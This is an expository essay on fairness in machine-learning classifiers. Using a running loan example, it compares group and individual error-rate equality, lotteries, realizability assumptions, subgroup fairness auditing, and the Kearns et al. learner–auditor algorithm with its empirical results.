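Long (2021), in *Fairness in Machine Learning: Against False Positive Rate Equality as a Measure of Fairness*, argues that a group's false positive rate need not be the risk of error that any member faces. The rate describes how the classifier's errors are distributed across the group. Long therefore rejects a common argument for equalising group rates, that members of a group with a high false positive rate face a higher risk of error, and concludes that equality of false positive rates does not measure fairness.

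The same is true of false negatives. With the cut-off at 65, the false negative rate north of the river is 0.5, but Ana's risk is 0 and Ben's is 1. If Ana moves south and nothing else changes, Ben is the only good borrower left in the north, so the northern rate rises to 1. The southern rate falls to one third, because the lender accepts Ana and Eva and refuses Farid. Equalised odds no longer holds, even though the lender treats every applicant as it did before.

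Castro and Loi make the same point in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*. The philosopher Sune Holm had defended equal group rates as a way of giving people with equal claims equal chances. They object that these have to be the chances of actual people. In their example, a website predicts from a visitor's data whether to show advertisements in Spanish. The same data always produce the same prediction, so each visitor's chance of an error is 0 or 1, while the error rate for a group lies somewhere in between.

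This objection does not apply to the individual version, because an individual error rate is one person's risk, given the classifier and that person's features. If the lender uses chances of 0.2 and 0.9, Ana and Ben each have a 0.1 risk of a wrongful refusal on either side of the river. The equal-error reading gives people what Castro and Loi say group rates fail to give them, provided that everyone who would repay has an equal claim to a loan.

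That proviso is open to dispute. In *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same prospects. According to a summary of the paper, this principle yields equalised odds if the true label justifies unequal outcomes. If the decision itself justifies them, the principle yields equal *predictive values*, so that an accepted applicant is equally likely to repay whichever group they come from. A third possibility is that the strength of the evidence justifies them. A lender who requires the same evidence from everyone will wrongly refuse good borrowers with weak records more often than good borrowers with strong ones. Someone who thinks this is fair will reject equal error rates for individuals as well as for groups.

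Long's paper contrasts equal false positive rates with calibration, because a classifier usually cannot have both. A version of this conflict remains when error rates are equal for every individual. Suppose a lender approves each good borrower with probability 0.9 and each bad borrower with probability 0.2. Borrowers then repay about 82% of approved loans in a group where half the applicants are good borrowers, but only 60% in a group where a quarter are. Applicants with the same label had the same chance of approval, but an approval is better evidence of creditworthiness in the first group. This is a strong objection only if fairness requires an approval to be equally good evidence in every group. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that it does, since people do not usually think that a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased.

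### Being wronged by a coin flip

Suppose the lender uses chances of 0.2 and 0.9. Ana and Ben would both repay, but Ana gets a loan and Ben, by bad luck, does not. The lender can tell Ben that he had the same chance as every other good borrower.

The best case for calling this fair comes from the philosopher John Broome. As Castro explains in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, fairness in this sense would mean giving it to neither, which would waste it. A lottery preserves some fairness by giving each patient a chance at the kidney as a *surrogate* for the kidney itself. If the lender had money for only three of its four good borrowers, Ben would be in much the same position as the patient who loses the lottery.

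But the lender may have enough money for all four, in which case refusing Ben frees no money for anyone else. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) raises this objection to randomising within a better-classified group until its error rate matches another group's, which harms the first group without helping the second. Similarly, if Ana is sure of a loan and Ben has a 90% chance, cutting Ana's chance to 90% makes their error rates equal but helps nobody. Raising Ben's chance to 100% would be better, but to do that only for good borrowers, a lender must be able to tell who they are.

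Uncertainty about who they are is another argument for lotteries. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning* (2024) argues that it is unfair to commit deterministically to mistakes, especially when a person faces many decisions. Three lenders that use the same cut-off of 65 will all refuse Ben, but if each gives him an independent 50% chance, as in the credit-score lottery, the probability that all three refuse him is 12.5%. In *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, Vredenburgh (2025) also argues that lotteries are sometimes fairer than cut-offs, particularly when the criteria are arbitrary and highly standardised, and that they are not only useful for breaking ties between equal claims.

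These arguments support giving Ben a chance, but they do not establish that his chance must equal Ana's or that equal chances make up for a bad result. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, argues that any fairness a lottery adds should count only after fairness in the outcome. On that view, the lender should first look for the rule whose actual loans and refusals are fairest, and consider chances only to choose between rules that are equally fair in this respect. The equal-error reading instead constrains the chances and places no direct limit on the outcome of the lender's draw.

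People who lose may also want more than an equal chance. Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues for a further condition, that the result could easily have gone the other way. An honest draw meets this condition for Ben, but the cut-off doesn't, because he would lose every time. Still, another applicant with the same features as Ben might win the draw that he loses. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) acknowledges that people could see such differences as unfair.

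Castro suggests that a fair lottery may not need real chance. Even if physics fixed the result of a kidney lottery in advance, the lottery could be fair as long as nobody lost because of something irrelevant, such as not having friends at the hospital. One could test this by asking whether a loser would have won if they had had such friends. This approach would allow some deterministic classifiers that the equal-error reading rules out. Someone would also have to decide which facts about a person are irrelevant, a judgement that equal error rates avoid by treating everything except the true label as irrelevant.

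The coin flip is hardest to defend when the decision imposes a harm. Suppose each defendant who would not reoffend has a 0.2 probability of being detained. A detained defendant can complain that the court treated them worse than others like them, or that it should not have detained them at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls the first kind of complaint comparative and the second non-comparative, and notes that some scholars would not count the second as a complaint about fairness. Equal individual error rates address only the comparative complaint, which a court could address just as well by detaining every defendant.

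## Why equal individual error rates require assumptions about the true labels

A decision maker can equalise individual error rates by treating everyone alike, without knowing anything about them. This is harder if its decisions should also depend on who will reoffend or repay. Kearns and colleagues wrote in 2019 that satisfying a constraint like this non-trivially requires "strong realizability assumptions".

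A classifier is *fair* here if it equalises individual error rates. As shown above, a fair classifier gives everyone with label 0 the same chance a of being accepted, and everyone with label 1 the same chance b, where a ≤ b.

### The chances reveal the labels

Suppose b is greater than a. Then anyone who knows the lender's probabilities also knows every applicant's label. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, an applicant with a 90% chance of a loan would repay, and one with a 20% chance would default. The deterministic rule

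h(x) = 1 if p(x) > (a + b)/2, and 0 otherwise

never makes a mistake. A fair classifier with b > a therefore contains a perfect classifier. If a = b instead, everyone has the same chance and the lender might as well not read the applications.

Even a tiny difference between a and b requires the lender to know the labels perfectly. With a = 0.50 and b = 0.51, the lender expects 3.96 errors on the eight applicants, compared with 4 for a coin toss. Someone who could only run the classifier, without seeing its probabilities, could still recover Ben's label. In 40,000 runs on his features, the classifier would accept him about 20,400 times if he would repay and about 20,000 times if he would default. Guessing "repay" whenever the count exceeds 20,200 is right about 98% of the time.

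A lender that has such a classifier could set a = 0 and b = 1 and stop making errors. It can therefore give every person the same error rates, and still do better than chance, only if it could also classify everyone correctly.

A deterministic classifier has even fewer options, because a and b must each be 0 or 1. It can refuse everyone, accept everyone or be right about everyone. Kearns and colleagues remark in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that one could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the group of people it misclassified, and they treat this as a reason not to demand equal rates for every conceivable group. If each person counts as a group, the accusation is correct for any imperfect deterministic classifier that doesn't treat everyone alike.

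The 2019 statement covers only false positive rates, which are easier to equalise. If the lender accepts only applicants with a credit score of at least 80, it accepts Ana and Eva, and all four bad borrowers have a false positive rate of 0. Ben and Farid would repay but are rejected, which this version of the rule allows. Anyone whose chance of acceptance differs from the shared false positive rate a must have label 1, so we can infer Ana's label from the lender's decisions, but not Ben's. The lender therefore has to be certain of some people's labels rather than everyone's.

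### An applicant the lender has never met

Suppose the lender has lent to all eight applicants, knows their labels, and has set a = 0.2 and b = 0.9. A ninth applicant, Iris, has a credit score of 66 and spends 30% of her income on debts. If she would repay, her chance of a loan should be 0.9. If she would default, it should be 0.2. Whatever chance q the lender gives her, it is wrong in one of these cases, and in one of them it is off by at least

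(b − a)/2 = 0.35

The lender can avoid this by setting a = b. Otherwise, it must rule out one of Iris's possible labels before lending to her.

The lender cannot do this from past loans alone. Two rules might both label all eight applicants correctly but give opposite predictions about whether Iris will repay. The lender needs an assumption that connects her to the people it has seen.

Realizability can provide that connection. The good borrowers among the eight have a score minus debt of 40 or more, and the bad ones have 30 or less. If the lender assumes that the true rule is a cut-off on this measure, the cut-off must lie between 30 and 40. An applicant at 55 would then certainly repay, but Iris, at 36, may or may not repay.

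More data narrows the gap. Suppose the lender knows the labels of n applicants drawn at random, and one more arrives from the same population. When all n + 1 are ranked on the measure, the new applicant can fall in the gap left by the others only if they are the lowest-ranked good borrower or the highest-ranked bad one. The chance of this is at most 2/(n + 1), or 0.2% after 999 loans. But if the measure can take any value, the gap never closes completely. Even with a correct assumption, a lender that sets b above a cannot promise exact fairness to every possible applicant.

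The lender also has to gather these labels fairly, which means giving everyone the same chance until it knows enough to tell people apart. Joseph and colleagues proved a link between fair learning and KWIK learning that makes this argument formal. With conjunctions, the wait could be exponentially long even though the lender's assumption was right.

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) studies what happens when the learner assumes nothing about the rule behind the labels. The paper divides the error rate outside some group by the error rate inside it, with a minimum value for the denominator to keep the ratio finite. For any learner and any amount of data, some noise-free labelling makes the expected ratio at least about 1/4. The paper concludes that clean data cannot guarantee fairness.

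The bound is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because equal error rates give a ratio of 1, which satisfies the lower bound of 1/4. The denominator never exceeds 1, so the ratio is always at least the error rate outside the group. A learner that gets a quarter of the people outside the group wrong therefore satisfies the bound, even if it does equally badly inside the group. The result is better evidence that a learner can stay badly wrong about people it hasn't seen, even with perfectly clean labels, if the labels could follow any rule.

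### Applicants with the same features and different labels

Ben has a credit score of 50, spends 10% of his income on debts and would repay. Suppose another applicant, Bo, has the same score and the same debts but would default. The classifier sees only their features, so it gives both men the same chance p. Ben would repay, so p = b. Bo would default, so p = a. Therefore

a = b

and because everyone shares these two chances, the entire population must have the same chance of a loan. One such pair is enough. If the lender could predict a million other applicants perfectly, it would still have to put all of them in the same lottery as Ben and Bo.

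A lender might be able to distinguish the two men by collecting more features, but not if Bo defaults because of something that happens after the loan, such as an accident at work. Than argues that cases like this are normal, because in most practical problems even the best possible rule makes some errors due to noise, ambiguity and unobserved causes.

A bound on the errors of classifiers that treat two groups equally provides a check on this argument. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, consider two groups that repay at different rates, r₁ and r₂, and a classifier with the same false positive rate a and the same true positive rate b in both. The acceptance rate in a group that repays at rate r is

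(1 − r)a + rb = a + r(b − a)

so the two acceptance rates differ by Δ = |r₁ − r₂| (b − a), taking b ≥ a. If a share s of the whole population would repay, the classifier's error rate is

s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a ≥ min(s, 1 − s) × (1 − (b − a))

Replacing b − a with Δ/|r₁ − r₂| gives the bound:

error ≥ min(s, 1 − s) × (1 − Δ/|r₁ − r₂|)

The first factor is the error rate from always guessing the more common label. In the COMPAS data that Smola and Smola use, the reoffending rates of black and white defendants differ by 13.2 percentage points. If a classifier has equal error rates for both groups and marks them as high-risk at rates only 3.3 points apart, it must make at least three quarters as many errors as always guessing the more common label would.

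Let one group be everyone with Ben's features, of whom 60% repay, and the other be everyone with Ana's features, of whom 90% repay. Within each group, everyone has the same chance of a loan whatever their label, so the group's false positive rate, true positive rate and acceptance rate are all equal. Equal error rates across the two groups then require equal acceptance rates, and Δ = 0. The bound implies that the lender does no better than always guessing the more common label, which agrees with the argument from Ben and Bo.

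Smola and Smola place individual notions of fairness outside their framework, and their theorem requires each group to include people with both labels. The theorem therefore does not cover a single person with a settled label, who forms a group with a repayment rate of either 0 or 1. This is the case where a perfect classifier can exist.

Equalising each person's total risk of error, instead of treating false positives and false negatives separately, does not solve the problem. Another of Than's theorems implies that if even the best rule makes errors on 20% of some group, a rule with equal error rates inside and outside that group must have an overall error rate of at least 20%. By the same reasoning, equalising error rates across individuals can require an even higher overall rate. If someone is equally likely to repay or default, the lender has a 50% chance of being wrong about them whatever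 it decides, so everyone else would need a 50% error rate too.

### Ranking expected quality instead of labels

The 2016 rule of Joseph and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses expected quality, not the label someone turns out to have. If 60% of people with Ben's features repay, then Ben and Bo both have a quality of 0.6. The rule requires equal chances for them, which the lender already gives them. People with Ana's features may still have a better chance, so the lender doesn't have to treat everyone alike because of noise in individual outcomes.

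The lender still needs an assumption to connect new applicants to past ones, in this case that quality has a known form, such as a linear one. Noise also slows learning. When features fully determine the label, one loan to someone with Ben's features reveals the label of everyone who shares them, but when labels are noisy, it takes on the order of 10,000 loans to distinguish a quality of 0.60 from one of 0.61.

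Räz proposes a related rule called *absolute individual fairness*. If two people's features imply the same probabilities for the true label, the classifier must give them the same probabilities for the prediction. For a loan, this means that applicants who are equally likely to repay must have equal chances of approval, and the case of Ben and Bo is not a problem. Räz warns that the rule restricts the classifier very little when the features are detailed, because hardly any two people then have exactly the same probability of repaying. The lender could refuse someone with a 61% probability and accept someone with 60%. The full rule of Joseph and colleagues forbids this however detailed the features are, because it also prevents a less qualified applicant from having a better chance than a more qualified one.

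### Rules that cannot separate the labels

A lender that knows every label may still be unable to use that knowledge if it is limited to certain kinds of rule. Suppose it can only approve applicants using a credit score cut-off, which it may draw at random. An applicant with a higher score then has at least as good a chance of approval as one with a lower score. Carla scores 70 and would default, while Farid scores 60 and would repay. If their chances of approval are a and b respectively, then a ≥ b. Fairness requires a ≤ b, so a = b.

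Mixing different kinds of rule can help. Suppose the lender tosses a coin between these two:

- Accept anyone with a credit score of at least 80.
- Accept anyone who spends no more than 15% of their income on debts.

The score rule accepts Ana and Eva, and the debt rule accepts Ben and Farid. Neither accepts a bad borrower. Each good borrower therefore has a 50% chance of a loan and each bad borrower has none, so the lottery is fair and useful even though each rule wrongly rejects two good borrowers. The class of rules doesn't have to include a perfect one, as long as some mixture of its rules separates the labels. The lender could then build a perfect rule by accepting anyone who passes either test.

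Than proved a version of this limit for groups. No cut-off on the credit score is right about more than two of Ben, Carla, Farid and Gita. A cut-off at 80 is right about all four of the other applicants, Ana, Dev, Eva and Hugo. If the lender must have the same error rate for both groups, it has to be wrong about at least half of each, so it must make errors about the second group that it could otherwise avoid.

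### What realizability covers

In its standard form, realizability means that some rule in a class known to the lender gives every person's true label. This excludes a pair like Ben and Bo and guarantees that the class can separate the labels. The assumption is slightly stronger than the lender needs, since a mixture of imperfect rules may be enough.

Realizability doesn't always let the lender use past applicants to predict new ones. If the class contains every conceivable rule, the assumption is true whenever the features determine the labels, but the lender can learn nothing about Iris from it. A useful assumption has to exclude most rules, and the more it excludes, the more likely it is to be wrong. The lender also needs enough data to find the right rule among those that remain.

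| What a useful classifier needs | Equal individual error rates | Ranking by expected quality | Does realizability guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the same features have the same label | required | not required | yes |
| The available rules can separate people | by label, perhaps through a mixture | by quality | yes, for labels |
| Past data settle enough about a new person | their label | how their quality compares with others' | only with a restricted class and enough data |

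The phrase "strong realizability assumptions" covers the form of the labels and the power of the available rules, but not the data needed to find the right rule. Kearns and colleagues likewise wrote in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that Joseph and colleagues had to make structural assumptions about the ground truth. Joseph and colleagues need the expected outcome to fit the assumed form, whereas a lender that equalises error rates needs the actual outcomes to fit it.

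### Permitting a small gap

Requiring exactly equal error rates may seem unreasonable, so suppose the rates for two people with the same label can differ by up to 0.1. Half of all applicants would repay, and the lender has a classifier that classifies 99% of applicants correctly. It makes equally many errors on applicants who would repay and applicants who wouldn't, and the lender doesn't know which decisions are wrong.

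Let the lender accept people marked 1 with chance u and people marked 0 with chance v. Most good borrowers have chance u, but the classifier has marked a few of them 0, and they have chance v. The rule therefore requires u − v ≤ 0.1. The lender's error rate is

0.99 × ½(1 − u + v) + 0.01 × ½(1 + u − v) = ½ [1 − 0.98(u − v)]

The first term covers people whom the classifier marked correctly, and the second covers the rest. If the rule allows a gap of u − v = 0.1, the lender's error rate rises from the original classifier's 1% to 45.1%, which is little better than a coin toss.

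A more accurate classifier hardly helps. With one error in a million, the rate is still 45.0%, because a single misclassified good borrower limits u − v to 0.1. The 2026 bound also gives 45% when half the population would repay and the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by 0.1.

The lender does slightly better if it knows which applicants it is unsure about. Suppose all its errors fall among the 2% of applicants it recognises as doubtful, half of whom would repay. It could accept applicants with probability 0.6 if it is confident they would repay, 0.5 if they are doubtful, and 0.4 if it is confident they would not repay. The chance of acceptance then differs by at most 0.1 between people with the same label, but by 0.2 between those it is confident would repay and those it is confident would not. The error rate falls to 40.2%.

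| Permitted gap between people with the same label | Error rate, doubtful cases unknown | Error rate, doubtful cases known |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | 45.1% | 40.2% |
| 0.25 | 37.8% | 25.5% |
| 0.5 | 25.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A lender that knows which of its cases are doubtful can recover its original accuracy by permitting a gap of 0.5 between individual error rates. Some good borrowers would then be certain of a loan, while others would have a 50% chance. If the lender doesn't know which cases are doubtful, it must permit a gap of 1 to recover that accuracy, which is no restriction.

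### Leaving some people unprotected

The lender could instead keep the promise exact but exempt a small fraction of people, say 1%. It could then use its 99% accurate classifier unchanged. The individual error rate would be 0 for everyone the classifier gets right and 1 for everyone else. Any deterministic classifier that is wrong about at most 1% of people passes, so the relaxed rule requires only ordinary accuracy. It exempts the people the classifier gets wrong, who have the most reason to complain.

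Researchers have relaxed metric fairness in a similar way. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) uses a definition from Rothblum and Yona in which two people's chances may differ by more than their distance plus a margin γ for at most a fraction α of pairs. Rothblum and Yona showed that this slack keeps fair learning possible for a broad range of classes. The 2021 proof requires that, once the distance is given, fairness depends only on the classifier and the distribution of people's features. With the label distance, however, the lender would have to know the true labels to check its own fairness.

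Counting pairs also hides how unevenly the unfairness falls. The lender's classifier treats two people with the same label differently in about 1% of all pairs. But a good borrower whom it wrongly refuses is treated worse than 99% of the other good borrowers, who make up about half the population. A good borrower whom it accepts is treated better than the good borrowers it refuses, who make up only 0.5% of the population, and the same as all other good borrowers.

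The unprotected people are unlikely to be a random sample. Chouldechova and Roth describe a majority whose members hire tutors for the SAT, take it several times and report only their best score, while members of a minority do none of this. A given score then predicts different college results in the two groups. A classifier that ignores group membership and minimises average error will fit the majority when it cannot fit both, because the majority counts for more in the average, so its errors will fall more heavily on the minority. Than adds that small groups are harder to learn about even from clean data, since a finite sample contains few of their members.

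Chouldechova and Roth report that a concerted effort to gather data can partly reduce the difference. Without such an effort, a promise to 99% of applicants could leave out half of a group that makes up 2% of the population. Limiting only the overall fraction would not prevent this, so the lender would also have to limit its errors within the group.

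## Weaker guarantees that drop the assumptions (2017–2019)

Equal individual error rates are useful only if the lender could classify everyone correctly. Two proposals avoid this requirement by averaging errors. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* averages over the members of a group, as equalised odds does, but covers a very large number of groups at once. *Average Individual Fairness* averages over many decisions about the same person. Neither assumes anything about the rule behind the true labels.

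### Fair by race and by sex, but not by both

Kearns and colleagues imagine a population that is half black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women in each race. A classifier accepts every black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else.

| Share accepted | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

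The classifier accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so it satisfies statistical parity for both. If half the people in every cell have a negative true label, the false positive rate is also 50% for each race and each sex. But the rate is 100% for black men and 0% for black women. Kearns and colleagues call this *fairness gerrymandering*, whether it is deliberate or an accidental result of ordinary training.

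*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) connects the problem to *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five Black women sued the carmaker over its seniority system. The court did not let them sue specifically on behalf of Black women, and the judge worried that protected classes would multiply. The number of groups does grow quickly, because if each subset of d attributes defines a group of everyone who has them, there are 2^d groups, or over a million for 20 attributes.

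### Choosing the groups in advance

A fairness definition cannot require equal error rates for every conceivable group, because one of those groups contains exactly the people the classifier got wrong. Someone could identify that group only after seeing the errors. Kearns and colleagues compare identifying a group this way to *overfitting*, in which a model fits accidental patterns in one dataset that don't hold in general.

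They therefore fix a family of groups beforehand, each defined by a simple function of people's protected attributes, such as race, sex and age. One family contains all combinations of attributes, such as "black and female and over 60". Another contains all *linear threshold* groups, each made up of everyone whose weighted sum of attributes exceeds some number. If Ana and Ben have the same protected attributes, they belong to the same groups, and the rule never compares them.

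### The definition and the people it leaves out

Let FP(D) be the overall false positive rate of classifier D and FP(D, g) its rate in group g. *Subgroup fairness* requires that, for every group g in the family,

Pr[x is in g and y = 0] × |FP(D) − FP(D, g)| ≤ γ

The first factor is the share of the population that belongs to the group and has a negative label. The second is the gap between the group's rate and the overall rate. False negatives and acceptance rates have matching definitions. With γ = 0.005, the permitted gap depends on the group's size as follows.

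| Share of the population in the group with a negative label | Largest permitted gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 percentage point |
| 10% | 5 percentage points |
| 1% | 50 percentage points |
| 0.5% or less | no limit |

A single person in a population of one million makes up 0.0001% of it, so the classifier can treat that person in any way. The definition therefore falls far short of equal error rates for each person, although Kearns and colleagues present it as a step between that standard and ordinary group fairness.

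Hsu and colleagues explain that the weighting accounts for estimates becoming less accurate as groups shrink. Suppose a lender refuses half of all applicants. By chance alone, it would refuse every member of a group of four one time in 16 (about 6%), and every member of a group of five one time in 32 (about 3%). At the usual 5% threshold, a group therefore needs at least five members before refusing all of them counts as evidence of bias. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) computes, for groups of any size, the share of refusals needed for an auditor to conclude that the classifier disadvantages the group.

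When an audit finds no disparity, the result is therefore ambiguous. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of audits for medical risk models, gives three possible explanations: there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small to test.

### How much data the guarantee needs

An auditor who checks a million groups on a small dataset will find some large gaps by chance. This danger depends on how flexible the family of groups is, not how many groups it contains. The standard measure is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of people whom the family can divide in every possible way. Suppose a group is everyone on one side of a straight line on a chart of age against income. Three people who don't lie on one line can be divided in all eight ways, but no four people can be divided in all 16, so the VC dimension is 3. For linear thresholds on d attributes, it is d + 1.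 The family of all conceivable groups can divide any number of people in every way, so its VC dimension is infinite.

Kearns and colleagues prove that, with m people in the data, the measured unfairness of every group is within about

√( (VC dimension of the classifiers + VC dimension of the groups) / m )

of its true value, ignoring constants and logarithms. This holds for any population and any labels, including noisy ones, and it replaces the realizability assumption. A lender with an imperfect classifier can obtain the guarantee because a group's rate is an average, which a sample can estimate without settling anyone's label in particular.

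Hébert-Johnson and colleagues independently proposed *multicalibration*, which applies the same idea to predicted probabilities. According to *Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2020), within each of many groups, the average outcome for people who receive the same prediction should match that prediction.

### Finding the most unfair group

Each additional attribute doubles the number of groups, and a million groups take too long to check one by one. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfair group faster than this is equivalent to a known learning problem.

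Consider only people with a negative label, and suppose the classifier accepts half of them. One group contains 20% of these people, and the classifier accepts 70% of its members, so it must accept 45% of the others. Now try to guess the classifier's decisions from group membership alone, by guessing "accepted" for members and "refused" for everyone else. The share of correct guesses is

0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.58

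which is better than a coin toss. In general, a group that contains a share s of these people and has a gap of b allows correct guesses with probability ½ + 2sb. The argument also runs the other way. If some rule in the family guesses the decisions better than chance, then the people it picks out, or those it leaves out, have an unusual false positive rate. Auditing a classifier is therefore the same task as learning to predict its decisions from protected attributes.

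This task is *weak agnostic learning*. "Agnostic" means no rule in the class needs to be perfect, so the learner doesn't assume realizability. "Weak" means the learner only has to beat guessing by some margin. Theorists believe agnostic learning is intractable in the worst case even for simple classes, including combinations of attributes and linear thresholds. So under standard assumptions, no auditor can find unfair groups of these kinds in a reasonable time on every dataset. Kearns and colleagues point out that practical learning methods often work well on problems that are hard in theory, and a method that can predict the decisions on a given dataset can also audit the classifier on it.

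Hsu and colleagues later studied whether auditing is easier on well-behaved data, assuming that the attributes follow a bell curve in every direction. They found an efficient method for groups whose boundary passes through the centre of the population, so that each group contains half the population. But they also proved that no efficient method can guarantee any useful audit for linear threshold groups in general, unless a problem that some cryptography relies on turns out to be easy.

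Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, extended the hardness result to the groups that contain half the population. This does not contradict the earlier method, because that method finds the worst group to within a fixed margin, while the 2026 result concerns margins that shrink very slowly as the number of attributes grows. Both results describe what happens as attributes are added without limit, so neither shows how hard it is to audit a classifier for 18 attributes.

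### A game between a learner and an auditor

To train a fair classifier, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two parts of an algorithm. A *learner* chooses classifiers and tries to keep errors and penalties low. An *auditor* chooses which group's unfairness to penalise. The version they tested repeats three steps:

1. The learner trains the classifier with the lowest total of errors and penalties, based on the groups flagged so far.
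2. The auditor considers a lottery among all the classifiers trained so far and looks for the group that it treats most unfairly.
3. If that group's unfairness exceeds γ, the auditor adds a penalty for it. Otherwise, it adds none.

The final classifier is this lottery, so Ana's chance of a loan is the share of the trained classifiers that accept her.

The penalty makes errors in the flagged group count more and also makes errors outside it count less. Suppose the group contains 10% of the people with negative labels and has too high a false positive rate, and the auditor puts a penalty of 10 on it, the maximum in the experiments. Under the formula for the learner's objective, a false positive in the group now counts ten times as much as before, while a false positive outside it has no weight, because it raises the overall rate and so narrows the gap. If the classifier decides whom to detain,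 the learner can make the rates more equal partly by detaining more people outside the group who would not have reoffended.

One version of the algorithm provably comes close to the most accurate fair lottery in a reasonable number of rounds. The proof assumes a subroutine that solves agnostic learning problems perfectly, and no efficient one is known. The tested version is simpler, but even with a perfect subroutine, it is guaranteed to succeed only as the number of rounds goes to infinity.

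### The Communities and Crime experiment

Kearns and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1990s records of 1,994 US communities, using 122 features to predict whether a community was among the 30% with the most violent crime. They treated 18 features as protected, most about race, such as the percentage of residents or police officers from each racial group. Both the classifiers and the groups were linear thresholds, and they used linear regression in place of the perfect subroutine.

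Always predicting low crime would be wrong for 30% of communities. The most accurate classifiers were wrong for 12% and had an unfairness of 0.025, which could mean a gap of 25 percentage points for a group that makes up 10% of the population. The algorithm also found classifiers with an error rate of 21% in which the auditor could detect no unfairness. Removing all detectable unfairness therefore gave up half of the improvement over the constant prediction. Most runs settled down after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds.

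Kearns and colleagues measured these figures on the same communities they used for training, and their bound guarantees little about new communities. Linear thresholds on 122 features and 18 attributes have VC dimensions of 123 and 19, so for 1,994 records the formula above gives √(142/1,994), or about 0.27. This is roughly ten times the unfairness of the most accurate classifiers. Because the bound covers the worst case, the researchers expected much better results in practice, but their experiment didn't test this.

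The "individuals" were also whole communities, so a false positive is a town wrongly classified as violent. The experiment therefore tests the algorithm rather than the treatment of any person.

### Whether ordinary group fairness would have been enough

Equal rates for each race and each sex might in practice produce nearly equal rates for their combinations. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested this on four datasets in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, comparing their algorithm with one by Agarwal and colleagues that equalises false positive rates only across groups defined by a single attribute.

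| Dataset | Records | Prediction | Protected attributes | Error rate of always guessing the commoner label | Did fairness by single attributes also give subgroup fairness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | high violent crime | 18 | 30% | no |
| Law School | 2,053 | passing the bar exam | 4 | 49% | almost |
| Adult | 2,021 | income of at least $50,000 | 3 | 50% | no |
| Student | 396 | course performance | 5 | 47% | no |

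On three of the four datasets, the single-attribute method left much more subgroup unfairness than the subgroup algorithm did. On the student data, the subgroup algorithm reduced measured unfairness to zero while raising the error rate by 2 percentage points. The single-attribute method never got below 0.002, and it raised the error rate by more than 3 points to get there. The law school data were the exception. The number of protected attributes doesn't explain this, since the Adult data have fewer and still showed a large difference.

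Much of the unfairness could be removed with a modest loss of accuracy. On Communities and Crime, the algorithm reduced unfairness from 0.026 to below 0.005 while the error rate rose from 12% to 16%. For a group that makes up 10% of the population, this reduces the gap from 26 percentage points to less than 5. Removing the remaining unfairness increased the error rate more steeply.

The algorithm performed less well on the Adult data, where it had not converged after about 180,000 rounds. Kearns and colleagues still found it useful there to search for classifiers with different trade-offs between accuracy and fairness.

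A greater worry is that linear regression may miss the worst group, which would make the trained classifier look fairer than it is. To check, the researchers reduced the protected attributes of Communities and Crime to two, the percentages of white and black residents, and measured the unfairness of each of 400 groups directly. At first, 61% of the groups had an unfairness above 0.02. The most accurate classifier wrongly marked communities as violent more often if they had many white and few black residents. By the seventh round this bias had reversed, and by the thirteenth it had reversed again. After 1,301 rounds, no group had an unfairness above 0.0028. The regression had therefore worked with two attributes, but measuring every group directly is impractical with 18, where the regression is more likely to miss one.

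### Later work on subgroups

Researchers have since focused on small groups and false alarms. If an auditor tests 1,000 groups that a classifier treats fairly, each at the 5% level, about 50 will look unfair by chance. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) presents a method that limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the groups it flags. An auditor who reports a specific group is alleging unfair treatment, so false alarms matter more than they do in the game, where the learner only needs to find somewhere to improve.

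*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) handles small groups during training by enforcing similar predictions only on those sets of subgroups that contain enough people to measure, including the groups defined by a single attribute. It needs only one auditing model, however many sets there are. The method protects someone in a tiny subgroup as a member of larger sets but not as a member of that subgroup, much as the 2017 weighting does.

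*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) uses a more exhaustive search than regression. Hsu and colleagues had warned about relying on such searches to certify fairness. Fast commercial solvers use rounded numbers and complicated shortcuts, so they can wrongly report that no harmed group exists, and the auditor would take that report as proof.

### An error rate over many tasks

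A group's error rate, however small the group, is still an average over different people. In 2019, Kearns and colleagues proposed averaging over tasks instead. A company that screens people for lenders, landlords and employers makes many predictions about the same person. The person's error rate can then be the share of those predictions that are wrong:

error(x) = average over tasks of Pr[the classifier for that task is wrong about x]

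A classifier that makes random choices can still contribute a fraction of an error, but the rate no longer depends on randomness. If Ben faces ten deterministic decisions and two are wrong, his error rate is 0.2.

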